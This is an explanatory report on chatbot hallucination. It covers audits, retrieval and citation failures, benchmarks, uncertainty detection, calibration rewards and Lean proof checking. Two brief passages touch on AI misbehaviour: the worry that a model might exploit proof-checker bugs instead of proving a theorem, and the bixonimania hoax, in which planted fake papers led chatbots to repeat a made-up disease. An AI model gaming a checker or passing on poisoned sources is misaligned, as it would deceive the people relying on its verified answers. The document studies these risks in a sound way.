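The finance and voting failure rates in the middle column are not directly comparable. The finance rate is about four times as high, but that study counted every omission as a failure, while the 14% for voting logistics covers only outdated and inaccurate facts. The only measure the two voting audits roughly share is the percentage of outdated or wrong answers, and their results are close, at 12% and 14%. This may be partly a coincidence, since they tested different products in different months and one of them chose difficult states.

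In Gardner's audit, chatbots refused, returned an error message or gave no answer for 32% of voting questions in Spanish, compared with 14% of the same questions in English. As on benchmarks, the error rate depends on whether the total includes these questions, but either way it doesn't show how many people got no help.

Comparisons within a single audit are sounder, because the questions and grading rules stay the same. The drop in performance from English to Spanish in the ISD study is good evidence that those chatbots served Spanish speakers worse, but the 45% failure rate in Spanish is a poor guide to how they would handle questions about pensions.

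### When members of the public do the asking

In most audits, a researcher writes a clear question and compares the reply with a reference answer. But a member of the public may leave out something important or misunderstand the reply. Bean and colleagues measured how much these problems matter in *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (2026), a randomised study led from the University of Oxford.

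Researchers gave 1,298 people in the UK medical scenarios written by doctors. Participants had to identify a condition that could explain the symptoms and decide what to do, with options ranging from staying at home to calling an ambulance. The researchers randomly assigned each person to use GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+, or to join a control group, who used whatever they normally would at home, such as a search engine.

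When the models received the full descriptions directly, they identified a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases and chose the right course of action in 56.3%. People who used the same models identified a relevant condition in fewer than 34.5% of cases and chose the right action in fewer than 44.2%. They did no better than the control group on either measure.

The models evidently had most of the medical knowledge they needed to name the condition, but much of it was lost in the conversation. Users often gave only some of the symptoms. The models also suggested several conditions, some of them wrong, and users did not reliably pick the right one. The gap was smaller for the choice of action, mainly because the models were much less accurate at that to begin with.

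All three models are old, and a newer chatbot that asks users more questions might do better. The participants were healthy people working from a written description. A patient with real chest pain could say more about it than the description did, but might also be frightened and forget to mention something. The results are therefore a poor guide to how often current chatbots mislead patients, but they are strong evidence that a model's score on medical questions can't be used to estimate how well people will do with its help.

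The researchers also tried replacing the participants with patients simulated by a language model, which would have made such studies much cheaper. The simulated patients' results did not predict where real people would fail.

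## Grounding answers in retrieved sources

Several of the chatbots in those audits had web search switched on and still gave voters an outdated deadline. Retrieval gives a model documents that fill many of the gaps left by its training, but it also adds steps between the question and the answer, and each step can go wrong.

### One question, step by step

Suppose the owner of an English bakery asks a chatbot in June 2024 whether she has to register for VAT, the British sales tax, because her taxable sales over the past year were £89,000. The right answer is no, because the threshold rose from £85,000 to £90,000 that April. A model answering from its training alone might well say yes, since most of its training text about the threshold would give the old figure.

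The model first writes a search query, such as "VAT registration threshold UK 2024". Without the year, the search is more likely to return older pages, and without the country, it may return the Irish rules. In many products the model can also skip the search, in which case it may give an outdated figure from its training data.

A search engine then ranks pages by how well they match the query. Many engines compare embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent the meaning of a text, so that a question about "sales" can match a page about "turnover". A common measure of the match is cosine similarity. The software multiplies the two lists number by number, adds up the results and divides by the lengths of both lists. Real embeddings have hundreds of numbers or more, but suppose they had only two. The query is (3, 4), a page from 2023 is also (3, 4), and the current official page is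 (4, 3). Each list has a length of √(3² + 4²) = 5, so the scores are

2023 page: (3 × 3 + 4 × 4) / (5 × 5) = 1.00

current page: (3 × 4 + 4 × 3) / (5 × 5) = 0.96

A search engine can rank an outdated page above a current one, because both are on the right subject and the ranking formula doesn't measure which is still correct. The engine can favour recent or official pages, but a blog post from last week may have copied a threshold that has since changed. For some questions no good page exists, and the engine returns the closest match anyway.

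Whole pages are often too long to give to the model, so the software splits them into passages and sends the ones that best match the question. This can separate a figure from its heading. In June 2024 the threshold for cancelling a VAT registration was £88,000. A passage that starts just below the heading about cancelling would contain a current, official figure for the wrong rule, and the bakery owner would seem to be over the limit.

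The model still writes its answer token by token. The retrieved passages make matching words more probable, but the model can still answer from its training data or copy the wrong number from the page. Earn Honest Dollar's *Calling the AI bluff* describes a September 2026 test of this second kind of error, run by a marketplace for AI services. The test used pairs of web pages that differed by one row. In each pair, one page gave the detail the model had to extract, such as the current price, and the other had only a decoy, such as "Was $493.00".

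When a page lacked the requested detail, 16 models made one up 70.7% of the time. That fell to 20.2% when the prompt told them to leave missing details blank and not to guess. However, a program that left every field blank would score perfectly on these pages, and each model ran only once. Some leading models do better with long documents. *HALC-Bench* (Dilmegani) tested whether models would invent evidence for a figure that was missing from a document. In results from August 2026, GPT-5.5 scored 98.1% and Claude Opus 4.8 scored 81.4%.

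The last step is to attach citations. In some products, the model generates citations as part of its text, so they are predictions too. Other products match sentences to passages after the text is written. Either way, the bakery owner could get the right answer with a link to a page on how to register that doesn't include the £90,000 figure.

### Three questions about a citation

A reader who sees a link after a sentence needs to know whether the source exists, whether it says what the sentence says, and whether it is right. The answers can differ, as four possible replies to the bakery owner show:

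| Threshold in the reply | Source it cites | Does the source exist? | Does it say this? | Is the figure right? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| £90,000 | A tax leaflet that the model invented | No | No | Yes |
| £88,000 | Official guidance, which gives this figure for cancelling | Yes | No | No |
| £85,000 | An accountant's page from 2023 | Yes | Yes | No |
| £90,000 | Official guidance from June 2024 | Yes | Yes | Yes |

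A program can often check that a source exists by opening the link. Somebody has to read the source to find out whether it supports the sentence, and they need evidence from elsewhere to find out whether the source is right. The invented leaflet also shows that a bad citation can accompany a true statement, so counting bad citations doesn't measure how many claims are false.

Keeping to a text and knowing the facts are separate abilities in models too. The University of Hong Kong scored several models, all now superseded, on how faithfully they kept to what the user gave them and how accurate they were about the world. OpenAI's o3 scored 100 for faithfulness and 49 for factual accuracy. Scores like these are the main argument for retrieval, because a model that handles supplied text well but recalls facts poorly should improve a lot when given the right text.

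### What search adds

Retrieving sources improves accuracy on short factual questions. GPT-5 got about half of SimpleQA right from memory when Kalai and colleagues tested it. *HalluHard* (Fan, Delsad and colleagues, 2026) reports that GPT-5 gets 95.1% with reasoning and web search. About 3% of SimpleQA's reference answers are probably wrong, so there is little room for improvement.

Harder searches leave more errors. According to Hacks/Hackers' *Google's New Benchmark Reveals Wide Gaps in AI Factual Accuracy*, GPT-5 scored 77.7% on Google's questions for models with search and 55.8% on its questions for models without it. The two sets contain different questions, so the difference between the scores is not the effect of search. (Hacks/Hackers also points out that Google designed the benchmark and that its own model came first.)

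### HalluHard

Fan and colleagues built HalluHard to test longer answers, where a model has to find details in documents and report them correctly. It has 950 starting questions, with 250 each on legal cases, research papers and medical guidelines, and 200 on programming. Another language model plays the user and writes two follow-up questions, so each conversation contains three replies. The prompt requires the model under test to cite a source for every factual claim.

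The checking program is itself a retrieval system. It splits each reply into single claims with their sources, then runs up to five rounds of searches for each claim. It opens web pages and PDFs in full, cuts them into blocks and keeps the most relevant blocks, about 1,500 words in total. A grader model, GPT-5-mini, then checks whether the source exists as described and whether it supports the claim. An earlier checker read only the snippets that appear in search results, so it could miss evidence in a table or a footnote.

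In one example from the paper, a model correctly cited the SimpleQA paper but said that the test covers "time-sensitive knowledge". SimpleQA questions are meant to have answers that do not change over time. Someone who checked only the title and authors of the cited paper would have missed the error.

A claim counts as a hallucination in HalluHard if the source doesn't exist or doesn't support it. That is broader than a false statement, because a true claim with the wrong source also counts. For programming, where citations are rare, the researchers instead counted replies that used packages or functions that don't exist. The results for the two models that they tested both with and without search were:

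| Hallucination rate | GPT-5.2 with reasoning, no search | The same with search | Claude Opus 4.5, no search | The same with search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Legal cases | 33.5% | 35.6% | 44.8% | 33.0% |
| Research papers | 75.3% | 52.6% | 84.0% | 29.6% |
| Medical guidelines | 74.0% | 48.8% | 85.6% | 29.2% |
| Programming | 32.2% | 15.8% | 25.7% | 29.0% |
| Average | 53.8% | 38.2% | 60.0% | 30.2% |

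Search lowered the average rate for both models and halved it for Opus. The rate rose by two or three points in two of the eight comparisons, GPT-5.2 on law and Opus on programming. Each figure is based on at most 1,500 claims or 600 programming replies, so differences that small could easily be due to chance.

Search probably improves a model's citations more than the truth of its answers. A model without search has to produce references from its training data, which is difficult even when it can state the facts correctly, so part of the improvement comes from having a source to cite.

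Even with search, the rates of unsupported claims are still high for anyone who needs every claim in an answer to be supported. If 30% of claims are unsupported and the errors are independent, an answer with five claims has about an 83% chance (1 − 0.7⁵) of containing at least one unsupported claim. In practice, errors probably cluster in some answers, which would make the true figure lower.

### Real papers that don't support the claim

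For the questions about research papers, Fan and colleagues also published separate failure rates for sources and for content. Subtracting the rate of bad sources from the total gives the share of claims that cite a real paper which doesn't support them:

| Claims about research papers | GPT-5.2, no search | GPT-5.2 with search | Opus 4.5, no search | Opus 4.5 with search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Source missing or wrongly described | 28% | 6% | 39% | 7% |
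| Source real, claim unsupported | 47% | 46% | 45% | 23% |
| Source real, claim supported | 25% | 47% | 16% | 70% |

Search removed most of the invented sources for both models. But the share of GPT-5.2's claims citing a real source that didn't support them hardly changed, at just under half. When one of its links led to a real paper with the right title, the paper supported the claim only about half the time.

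One likely reason is that many papers are available mainly as PDFs, which the models could not open directly from the links they found. They could cite such a paper from its title and summary and then fill in the details. Opus cited encyclopedias more often, while GPT-5.2 found research papers more often. Part of Opus's lead may therefore come from its use of encyclopedia articles, which are easier to report correctly, though a specialist may need the paper.

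In the three subjects with citations, hallucination rates generally rose in later replies, and between 3% and 20% of the incorrect references in a model's first reply appeared again later. The model receives the whole conversation each time it writes, including its own mistakes, so by the third reply it can treat a bad source from the first as established. In programming, the rate fell, apparently because follow-up questions narrowed the task to fixing one function.

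The checker also makes mistakes. Two postgraduate students marked more than 120 claims from ten replies about research, and the checker agreed with their shared verdict on content 87.9% of the time, while the students agreed with each other 92.5% of the time. The published rates could therefore be several points too high or too low. For example, the checker will count a sound claim as a hallucination if it misses the passage that supports it. Newer models have also replaced GPT-5.2 and Opus 4.5, and may read sources better.

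### Bixonimania

Even a checker that never misread a source would pass a false claim if the source made the same claim. Almira Osmanovic Thunström and her team at the University of Gothenburg tested this risk by inventing a disease called bixonimania, in which blue light from screens supposedly causes sore eyes and darkens the skin around them. The team first used the name in a blog post in March 2024, then posted two papers under fake authors' names on a preprint server, a website where researchers publish work before other experts have reviewed it.

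The hoax papers contained deliberately obvious clues that they were fake. The name of the invented disease ended in "-mania", a psychiatric suffix that no doctor would give to an eye condition. The lead author's university and its city don't exist. One paper thanked a professor at Starfleet Academy for the use of her laboratory aboard the USS Enterprise, and listed the Professor Sideshow Bob Foundation among its funders.

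Chatbots repeated the claims anyway. Microsoft's Copilot called bixonimania "an intriguing and relatively rare condition", and Google's Gemini said that too much blue light caused it. By 2026, chatbots were suggesting the disease to users who had never heard the name and listed only the symptoms.

The experiment doesn't show how often this happens, and it can't fully establish whether a chatbot found the papers through a search or learned them in training. In both cases the answer matched its source, so a citation check like the one in HalluHard would have found a real document containing the same claim.

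HalluHard also reports a separate test of short questions, in which models abstained more often about artworks and papers the researchers had invented than about real but obscure ones. Fan and colleagues suggest that models guess about obscure items because the training text contains just enough about them to encourage it, whereas it contains nothing about invented ones. Thunström's team had supplied such traces for a made-up word by planting pages about it. Those pages were also the only ones a search for the word could find, so even a perfect ranking would have put a fake at the top.

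The fake preprints fooled people too. A paper in *Cureus*, a peer-reviewed medical journal, cited one of them, and the journal retracted the paper in March 2026. A second source strengthens a claim only if it is independent of the first, and anyone who looked for a second source on bixonimania before the retraction could have found this paper, which relied on the same invention.

After *Nature* reported on the hoax in April 2026, several chatbots began to give correct answers. The models may have changed, but for products with search, a simpler explanation is that a search for "bixonimania" now returned articles about the hoax. Users cannot rely on this kind of correction, because *Nature* does not report on most false claims.

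### Legal and medical tools

Companies that sell retrieval tools to professionals can avoid some of these problems by limiting searches to a library they maintain, such as published court decisions or official treatment guidelines. Fake preprints are unlikely to get into such a library, and editors can mark a ruling that a later court has overturned.

In *Hallucination-Free?* (2025), Magesh, Surani and colleagues at Stanford and Yale tested how well retrieval worked in law, where vendors had promised "hallucination-free" citations. They put about 200 questions to research tools from LexisNexis and Thomson Reuters, the two main legal publishers in the United States, and counted an answer as a hallucination if it was wrong or if its source did not support it. The tools hallucinated on 17% to 33% of questions, compared with 43% for GPT-4 without retrieval.

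In one answer, a tool applied a test for abortion laws from a Supreme Court decision that the court had overruled in 2022. The decision was real and did contain that test, so the answer would have met a promise that every linked case exists. Such a promise protects lawyers from citing invented cases in court filings, but they have to check whether a case still applies.

Those results are dated, because the companies have had two years to improve the tools. HalluHard took most of its legal questions from the Stanford study, and on these about a third of the claims by GPT-5.2 and Opus 4.5 failed even with search. But it tested general models searching the open web and counted single claims instead of whole answers, so it can't show whether legal products have improved. The Pakistani trial of JudgeGPT, which retrieves rulings and statutes for judges, can't show this either, because it measured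 how many cases the courts resolved and not how often the tool cited the law correctly.

The medical results in HalluHard have a similar limit. GPT-5-mini wrote those questions from guidelines that were public before 2023, and 29% of Opus's claims still failed even with search. A hospital tool that searched only current guidelines would avoid many bad pages, but it would still have to find the paragraph for the right group of patients and report the dose correctly.

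Whether a retrieval tool saves time therefore depends on how long its citations take to check. The bakery owner can open the official page and look for £90,000 in under a minute. The two students who checked HalluHard's research claims needed around ten hours for about 120 of them, or five minutes each, because they had to understand the papers first. A lawyer or doctor who checks at that rate still gets a useful list of sources. But someone who relies on the answer without reading them is trusting the model to have picked the right documents and interpreted them correctly.

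## Detecting uncertainty and declining to answer

Checking sources takes time, so knowing which answers need it most would help. Researchers look for warning signs in the confidence a model states, the probabilities it assigns to its own words, the differences between its answers when it gets the same question several times, and the activity inside the network. A product can use any of these signals to attach a warning, run a search or decline to answer.

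### Stated confidence and word probabilities

The most direct way to detect a model's uncertainty is to ask for its confidence, as a percentage, along with its answer. *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?* reports that when researchers did this with thousands of factual questions, models from several families reported high confidence in wrong answers and gave figures near zero when they declined to answer. The percentage therefore added little information beyond the wording of the reply.

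Developers can also read the probability that the model gave to each token. Multiplying these gives the probability of the whole reply, so a reply of three tokens with probabilities of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.5 has a probability of 0.36. Long replies get low scores on this measure, so researchers often use an average per token instead. A reply's probability can also be fairly low because the model divides its probability between different wordings of the same answer, such as "Paris", "It's Paris" and "France's capital is Paris".

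When a model writes out its reasoning, the reasoning usually reaches an answer before the model writes its final one, so the words of the final answer are highly probable whether or not it is right. In *Beyond Binary Rewards*, Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025) measured this in a small reasoning model and found an average gap of 36 percentage points between the probability of its answers and their accuracy. Still, when they paired a right answer with a wrong one, the right one had the higher probability 72% of the time. Such probabilities can therefore help to sort answers even when they are far too high to treat as the chance that an answer is right.

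### Semantic entropy

Comparing repeated answers by meaning avoids mistaking different wordings of the same answer for different answers. The two-answer check that Kalai and colleagues ran on SimpleQA is a simple version of this. In *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy* (*Nature*, 2024), Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues proposed a more graded version, which scores how widely a model's answers are spread over different meanings.

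Suppose a model answers "In what year did the Severn Bridge open to traffic?" ten times. A second model compares the answers and groups two together if each implies the other. Six answers mean 1966, three mean 1961 and one means 1969, however they word it. If pᵢ is the share of answers in group i, the semantic entropy is

SE = −Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ = −(0.6 ln 0.6 + 0.3 ln 0.3 + 0.1 ln 0.1) = 0.31 + 0.36 + 0.23 = 0.90

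Ten answers with the same meaning would score 0, and ten with ten different meanings would score ln 10, or about 2.30. The formula doesn't set a cut-off for scores that are too high, so whoever uses it has to choose one.

Farquhar and colleagues tested semantic entropy on 30 combinations of models and question sets. In pairs of one right and one wrong answer, the wrong answer had the higher entropy 79% of the time, compared with 69% or 70% for the rival methods, which included entropy calculated without grouping answers by meaning. The models, such as Llama 2, are now several generations old. More recently, *BEACON* (2026) reports 60% for semantic entropy and 82% for its own detector, which combines 31 signals. The two tests used different questions, and BEACON's developers had an interest in their own detector doing well, so the drop doesn't show that semantic entropy has become less effective.

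The grouping step can also go wrong. One model sometimes answered "1998" and sometimes "1 October 1998" when asked when the broadcaster BSkyB launched its digital service. The software put these in separate groups, which made a correct answer look doubtful. The method also takes more computation, because a product has to generate about ten answers and compare them to show one.

### Errors that repeat

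If all ten answers had been 1961, the semantic entropy would have been 0, the same as if all ten had been right. Farquhar acknowledged this in an announcement by the University of Oxford (2024): "If an LLM makes consistent mistakes, this new method won't catch that."

Errors that a model repeats in every sample are fairly common. *Diversity-Oriented Fine-Tuning for Uncertainty-Based Hallucination Detection* (2026) found that about 12% of the hallucinations of an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model on one question set were identical in all ten samples. In *Too Consistent to Detect*, Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025) compared models of different sizes from the Qwen and Llama families. Larger models made far fewer errors that varied between samples, but about as many, or slightly more, that appeared in all 15 samples. Repeated errors therefore make up a larger share of the errors in larger models.

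Tan and colleagues also tested how well each kind of signal separates right answers from wrong ones. The table gives the share of pairs, each with one right and one wrong answer, that each signal ranks in the correct order, averaged over four models and two question sets. Random ordering would give 50%.

| Signal | Errors that vary | Errors that repeat |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of the answer's words | 75% | 56% |
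| Probability of "true" when the model assesses its own answer | 79% | 66% |
| Semantic entropy | 88% | 46% |
| Internal activity | 89% | 75% |
| Internal activity of two models | 92% | 83% |

Semantic entropy does worse than chance at detecting repeated errors because these errors score close to 0, while some right answers vary a little and score higher. This follows largely from how the researchers selected the errors. The results for internal activity are more informative. They come from a probe, a small program that learns to predict errors from the numbers inside a model. This probe was trained on a different question set. It was less accurate on repeated errors but kept much of its accuracy.

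A second model helps because different models often repeat different mistakes. When Qwen2.5-14B made the same error in every sample, Llama 3.1 70B made that error only 9.6% of the time.

### Rephrasing the question

A model that repeats an error under one wording may still get the question right under another. In *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?*, Hazel Kim and colleagues used this to sort wrong answers into types. They asked a model each question in its original wording and in 30 paraphrases that added no hints, using several instructions and five settings for random sampling.

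If the original answer is wrong but any other attempt succeeds, the error is a semantic illusion, named after the Moses question. If no attempt succeeds and the model never expresses doubt, it is a confabulation. The researchers class questions that the model never gets right, but on which it expresses doubt at least once, as expressed uncertainty, and don't count these as hallucinations. (Farquhar and colleagues use "confabulation" in nearly the opposite sense, for an arbitrary error that changes from one sample to the next.)

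The test used quiz questions and two fairly small models, Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 3 12B. Semantic illusions made up 62% of the errors, confabulations 36% and expressed uncertainty 2%. When the researchers added an instruction that invited the model to say "I don't know", confabulations fell to 4% and expressed uncertainty rose to 32%. A single sentence in the prompt can therefore lead a model to express doubt in many cases where it would otherwise give a confident wrong answer. But these figures cover only wrong answers, so they don't show how often the added sentence would stop a model from giving a right one.

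Even for semantic illusions, the models rarely gave the correct answer. For half of these questions, Gemma got at most about 17% of the paraphrases right, and Llama at most about 13%. A user who rewords a question once will probably get another wrong answer.

The label also depends on which paraphrases the researchers tried. One more paraphrase can turn a confabulation into an illusion by producing the right answer, but not the reverse, so the share of confabulations is an upper limit on how often the model can't reach the answer. The labels settled at about ten paraphrases, where they matched those from the full set of 30 with a kappa of about 0.8. Lucky guesses are harder to rule out. A model that picks at random from ten possible answers has about a 65% chance of being right at least once in ten tries, and the test would then label its error an illusion.

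Kim and colleagues used these labels to re-examine 14 published methods for detecting or correcting hallucinations, which saw only the original questions. Seven of the methods detect errors from some measure of uncertainty. Their average results, without the invitation to say "I don't know", were:

| | Confabulations | Semantic illusions | Expressed uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hallucination score (0 to 1) | 0.54 | 0.43 | 0.61 |
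| Share that detectors missed | 34% | 36% | 23% |
| Share of detected errors that methods corrected | 4% | 30% | 0% |

The detectors gave their highest scores to openly uncertain replies, where the reader already had a warning. A detector can therefore do well on a test that counts those replies as hallucinations and still miss about a third of the confident errors. The individual methods varied widely, so the difference between 34% and 36% means little. When the prompt included the invitation, the detectors missed half of the confabulations, though few were left.

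Corrections worked far better on semantic illusions than on confabulations. Part of this gap is expected, since a question that a model never gets right is harder to fix without new information. But even methods that supplied outside knowledge corrected only about 20% of confabulations, presumably because that knowledge often did not include the missing fact.

Different signals also suited different errors. Methods based on stated doubt were best at finding openly uncertain replies and worst at finding confabulations. Comparing answers led to the most corrections of semantic illusions. Among the uncertainty signals, internal activity was best at finding confabulations. Each group contained only two to four methods, so these rankings are tentative.

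The researchers recommend trying other wordings of the question before adding retrieval. Of the 91 papers on hallucination they examined, 15% concluded that outside knowledge was necessary, but most of those had never tested whether rephrasing the question removed the error.

### Signals of familiar and unfamiliar subjects

Much of the recent research on internal activity builds on *Do I Know This Entity?* (2024), in which Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues used a sparse autoencoder. This tool breaks down the numbers inside a model into features, many of which have a recognisable meaning. In Google's Gemma 2, the team found one feature that was active almost only for subjects the model could answer questions about, and another for subjects it could not. The same two features distinguished known from unknown players, films, songs and cities. For example, the second was active for "Turquoise Submarine",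 an invented Beatles song.

Strengthening the "unknown" feature made the smallest version of Gemma 2 decline almost all of 100 questions about unfamiliar subjects, but it could also make the model decline a question about a famous basketball player. Strengthening the "known" feature could make the model invent facts about a player who doesn't exist. These effects were weaker in the larger models.

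Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) describes a similar mechanism in Claude 3.5 Haiku. The model declines to answer by default, but a feature that activates for familiar subjects switches this default off. The feature activates for the basketball player Michael Jordan but not for the unknown name Michael Batkin. When researchers activated it artificially, the model fairly consistently claimed that Batkin plays chess.

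The feature can also misfire without interference, when the model recognises a name but knows nothing else about the person. This could explain why models in HalluHard's short test guessed more often about obscure artworks than about invented ones. Anthropic cautions that its method captures only a fraction of the model's computation, and that analysing a prompt of a few dozen words takes hours of work.

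These features indicate whether a subject is familiar, but that isn't enough to tell whether a particular claim about it is true. *Features as Rewards* (Prasad, Watts and colleagues, 2026) describes probes for single claims, trained on Gemma 3 12B with labels from a larger model that had web search. One probe marks factual claims in Gemma's text, and another estimates the probability that each is false. If that probability is high, the system prompts Gemma to keep, withdraw or correct the claim. Further probes score the withdrawals and corrections, and the researchers used these scores as rewards to train Gemma.

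The full system reduced hallucinations by 58%. Only 10 percentage points of this came from the trained model making fewer false claims in the first place. Another 35 points came from inserting corrections into the text as the model wrote it, which apparently helped it avoid later errors, and 13 came from corrections that fixed the original error. Most of the benefit depends on keeping the monitoring system running. That system also needs access to the model's internals, which the developer has but a customer using a chatbot through its website does not.

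### Rewards for calibrated confidence

Developers can also train a model to give better warnings in its replies. Ordinary training for reasoning rewards only right answers, so a lucky guess earns as much as a well-founded answer. Damani and colleagues added a penalty for misplaced confidence:

reward = correct − (confidence − correct)²

Here "correct" is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. If an answer has a 70% chance of being right and the model's stated confidence is 70%, the average reward is 0.7 × (1 − 0.3²) + 0.3 × (0 − 0.7²) = 0.49. If the stated confidence is 100%, the average is 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.40. For any answer, the average reward is highest, at p², when the stated confidence equals the true chance p of being right. Because p² rises with p, the average reward is also highest when the model chooses the answer most likely to be right.

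Researchers used a new reward to train a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on questions that required it to combine facts from several paragraphs, some of which they had removed. Its accuracy was 62.1%, compared with 63.0% after ordinary training, while the average gap between confidence and accuracy fell from 37 percentage points to 3. On six other question sets, ordinary training widened the gap from 40 points to 46, but the new reward reduced it to 21. Training on one kind of question therefore improved calibration on others, though it was still poor.

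The first term of the reward is essential because a model can be perfectly calibrated by giving no useful answers and stating no confidence in them. *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration* (2026) reports that a small model rewarded only for calibration had a calibration error below one percentage point, but abstained on about 94% of questions and answered fewer than 1% correctly.

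### Rewards for abstaining

A stated confidence still leaves someone to decide whether it is high enough. He, He and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets*, trained a model to follow a target in the prompt. The user asks for an accuracy of at least p among the questions the model answers, and the training reward is

1 for a right answer, −p/(1 − p) for a wrong answer, and 0 for an abstention

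The training here uses the scoring that Kalai and colleagues proposed for open rubrics, so a wrong answer loses 9 points when the target is 90%.

An earlier attempt with the same reward had failed, and the model behaved much the same whatever the target. He and colleagues traced this to a routine step in the training. The model writes several replies to a question, and the software subtracts the group's average from each reward, then divides by the spread of the rewards. Suppose two replies are wrong and two are abstentions. With a penalty of 1, the rewards are −1, −1, 0 and 0, which become −1, −1, 1 and 1. With a penalty of 9, they are −9, −9, 0 and 0, which also become −1, −1, 1 and 1, so the division removes the difference between a mild penalty and a severe one.

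He and colleagues dropped the division. They also gradually scaled down the rewards at high targets during training, because very large penalties would otherwise have dominated it. With a 4-billion-parameter model and eight question sets, raising the target from 10% to 90% increased abstentions from about 19% to 49%, and accuracy on the answered questions from about 68% to 81%, nine points short of the highest target.

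At these rates, 100 questions would produce roughly 55 right answers and 26 wrong ones at the low target, and 41 right and 10 wrong at the high target. The high target prevented 16 errors but withheld 14 right answers. The trade-off was better on competition mathematics, where modest targets removed many wrong answers and hardly any right ones.

### Choosing a threshold

The right setting depends on what happens after an abstention. Suppose a helpline passes each unanswered question to a member of staff, which costs £5, and that the staff always get it right. If a wrong answer costs £50, the chatbot should answer only when the expected cost of an error is below £5, which means its chance of being right must be above 90%. The actual choice is between the settings available, and the results from He and colleagues give the following costs per 100 questions:

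| Cost of a wrong answer | Low target (10%) | High target (90%) | Staff answer everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| £5 | £225 | £295 | £500 |
| £20 | £615 | £445 | £500 |
| £50 | £1,395 | £745 | £500 |

When errors cost little, the strict setting wastes staff time on questions the chatbot would have answered correctly. When an error costs £20, the strict setting is the best choice. At £50, both settings cost more than having no chatbot, even though one is labelled with the calculated threshold of 90%. The model's answers at that setting are right only 81% of the time.

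Because a model may not meet the theoretical threshold, it is safer for a deployer to try a range of cut-offs on several hundred real questions with known answers, and count the right answers, wrong answers and abstentions at each. This works for any of the signals, including semantic entropy. Statistical techniques called conformal methods use such a sample to set a cut-off with a guaranteed limit on the error rate. However, Huang (2026), in *Training-Free Interventions for Hallucination in Large Language Models*, points out that this control depends on the setting in which the deployer calibrated it. A cut-off based on last year's questions may fail when the rules change or customers start asking about something new.

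Overall figures can also hide a subject where the threshold doesn't work. He and colleagues trained a larger model, with 30 billion parameters, which fell short of its targets by an average of only 0.1 percentage points across all the questions. On the obscure facts in SimpleQA, it fell short by 37 points. A helpline that tested only overall accuracy could miss such a failure, so it should count errors separately for each type of question and send the worst types straight to staff.

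## Checks outside the model and responsibility for errors

A threshold can decide which answers a helpline sends to its staff, but the staff then need a way to find out whether those answers are right. An outside check compares an answer with something other than the model that wrote it, such as the rules of logic, an official record or a person's knowledge. In rough order of strength, the common ones are:

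| Check | What a pass establishes | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Formal proof checking | The conclusion follows from the axioms | Whether the formal statement means what people think it means |
| Running code against tests | The program gives the expected results on the tested inputs | Every other input, and whether the expected results are right |
| Comparison with a database | A matching record exists | Whether the record is correct, current and relevant |
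| A second model | Another model raised no objection | Errors that both models make |
| Human review | Whatever the reviewer looked up | Everything else |

Human review ranks last among the checks because a reviewer's approval can follow anything from a quick glance to a week of work. The best human review belongs much higher, and all the other checks rely on people at some point.

### A proof too long to read

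On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released an AI-written proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. The proof is 17 million lines long. Reading it at one line per second without a break would take more than six months, yet mathematicians and programmers certified it as correct the next day.

They could do this because the proof is in Lean, a language for proofs that a computer can check. Hales (2026), in *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover*, defines a formal proof as one checked exhaustively, down to the foundations of mathematics and the basic rules of logic. In Lean, a small program called the kernel does this checking and accepts a step only if a rule allows it. The kernel would reject a proof that turned −(a − b) into −a − b, an error that a tired human referee might miss.

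*Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), by the Lean and Mathlib communities, lists four conditions that the proof had to meet. First, the formal statement had to express the real Riemann hypothesis, and experts had already vetted the version in Mathlib, Lean's main library of mathematics. Second, the code had to compile without errors, and dozens of people reported that it did. Third, the statement that the code proved had to match Mathlib's, so two independent programs compared them. Fourth, the proof had to be valid, and several proof checkers written in different programming languages accepted it.

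Using several checkers protects against bugs in any one of them, because a bug in one would probably not be in the others, as Breitner (2026) explains in *Riemann con leche*. In 2026 AI models became very good at finding such bugs, and some people worried that a model might exploit one instead of proving a theorem. Breitner has not seen any AI agent attempt this unless asked to, but he wrote a new checker, con-leche, which comes with a formal proof that it can't accept a false proof, assuming that standard set theory is sound. Con-leche accepted the Riemann proof too, as did an older checker, nanoda, which took less than 28 minutes according to Sutherland (2026), in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*.

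People judged only the statement of the hypothesis, which is a few lines long, and left the other 17 million lines to the checkers, so nobody had to follow the argument or find it convincing. Mathematicians still have to identify the new ideas in the proof, because a certificate of correctness doesn't explain why a theorem is true.

### What a checked proof leaves open

A proof checker can't determine whether it has been given the right theorem to check. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a blog by mathematicians who use Lean, gives an example with Fermat's Last Theorem. The theorem says that no positive whole numbers satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is greater than 2. A two-line version in Lean looks right but doesn't exclude zero, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³. Lean accepts the statement as properly written, although it is false.

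If the statement in the Lean code were false, the mistake would soon come to light because nobody could prove it. A true statement that is weaker than the advertised theorem is more likely to mislead. In October 2026, OpenAI posted 722 mathematics manuscripts by an unreleased model, about 45% of them with Lean code. Of 290 theorems that came with code, Xena found around 38 for which the code didn't state the paper's main result. One paper claims to prove Lech's multiplicity conjecture, a problem open since 1960, but the main theorem in its code is only one of the paper's corollaries. OpenAI had never claimed that the code proved more than that, but a reader who saw "checked in Lean" might easily have assumed that the check covered the main result.

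Some statements are also too long to vet quickly. The classification of finite simple groups, a theorem about symmetry, now has a formal proof whose statement depends on about 5,600 lines of definitions, most of them AI-generated. Xena's writer had not met anyone who claimed to have checked them all carefully. The statement of the Riemann hypothesis was much easier to check because Mathlib already contained every definition it needed.

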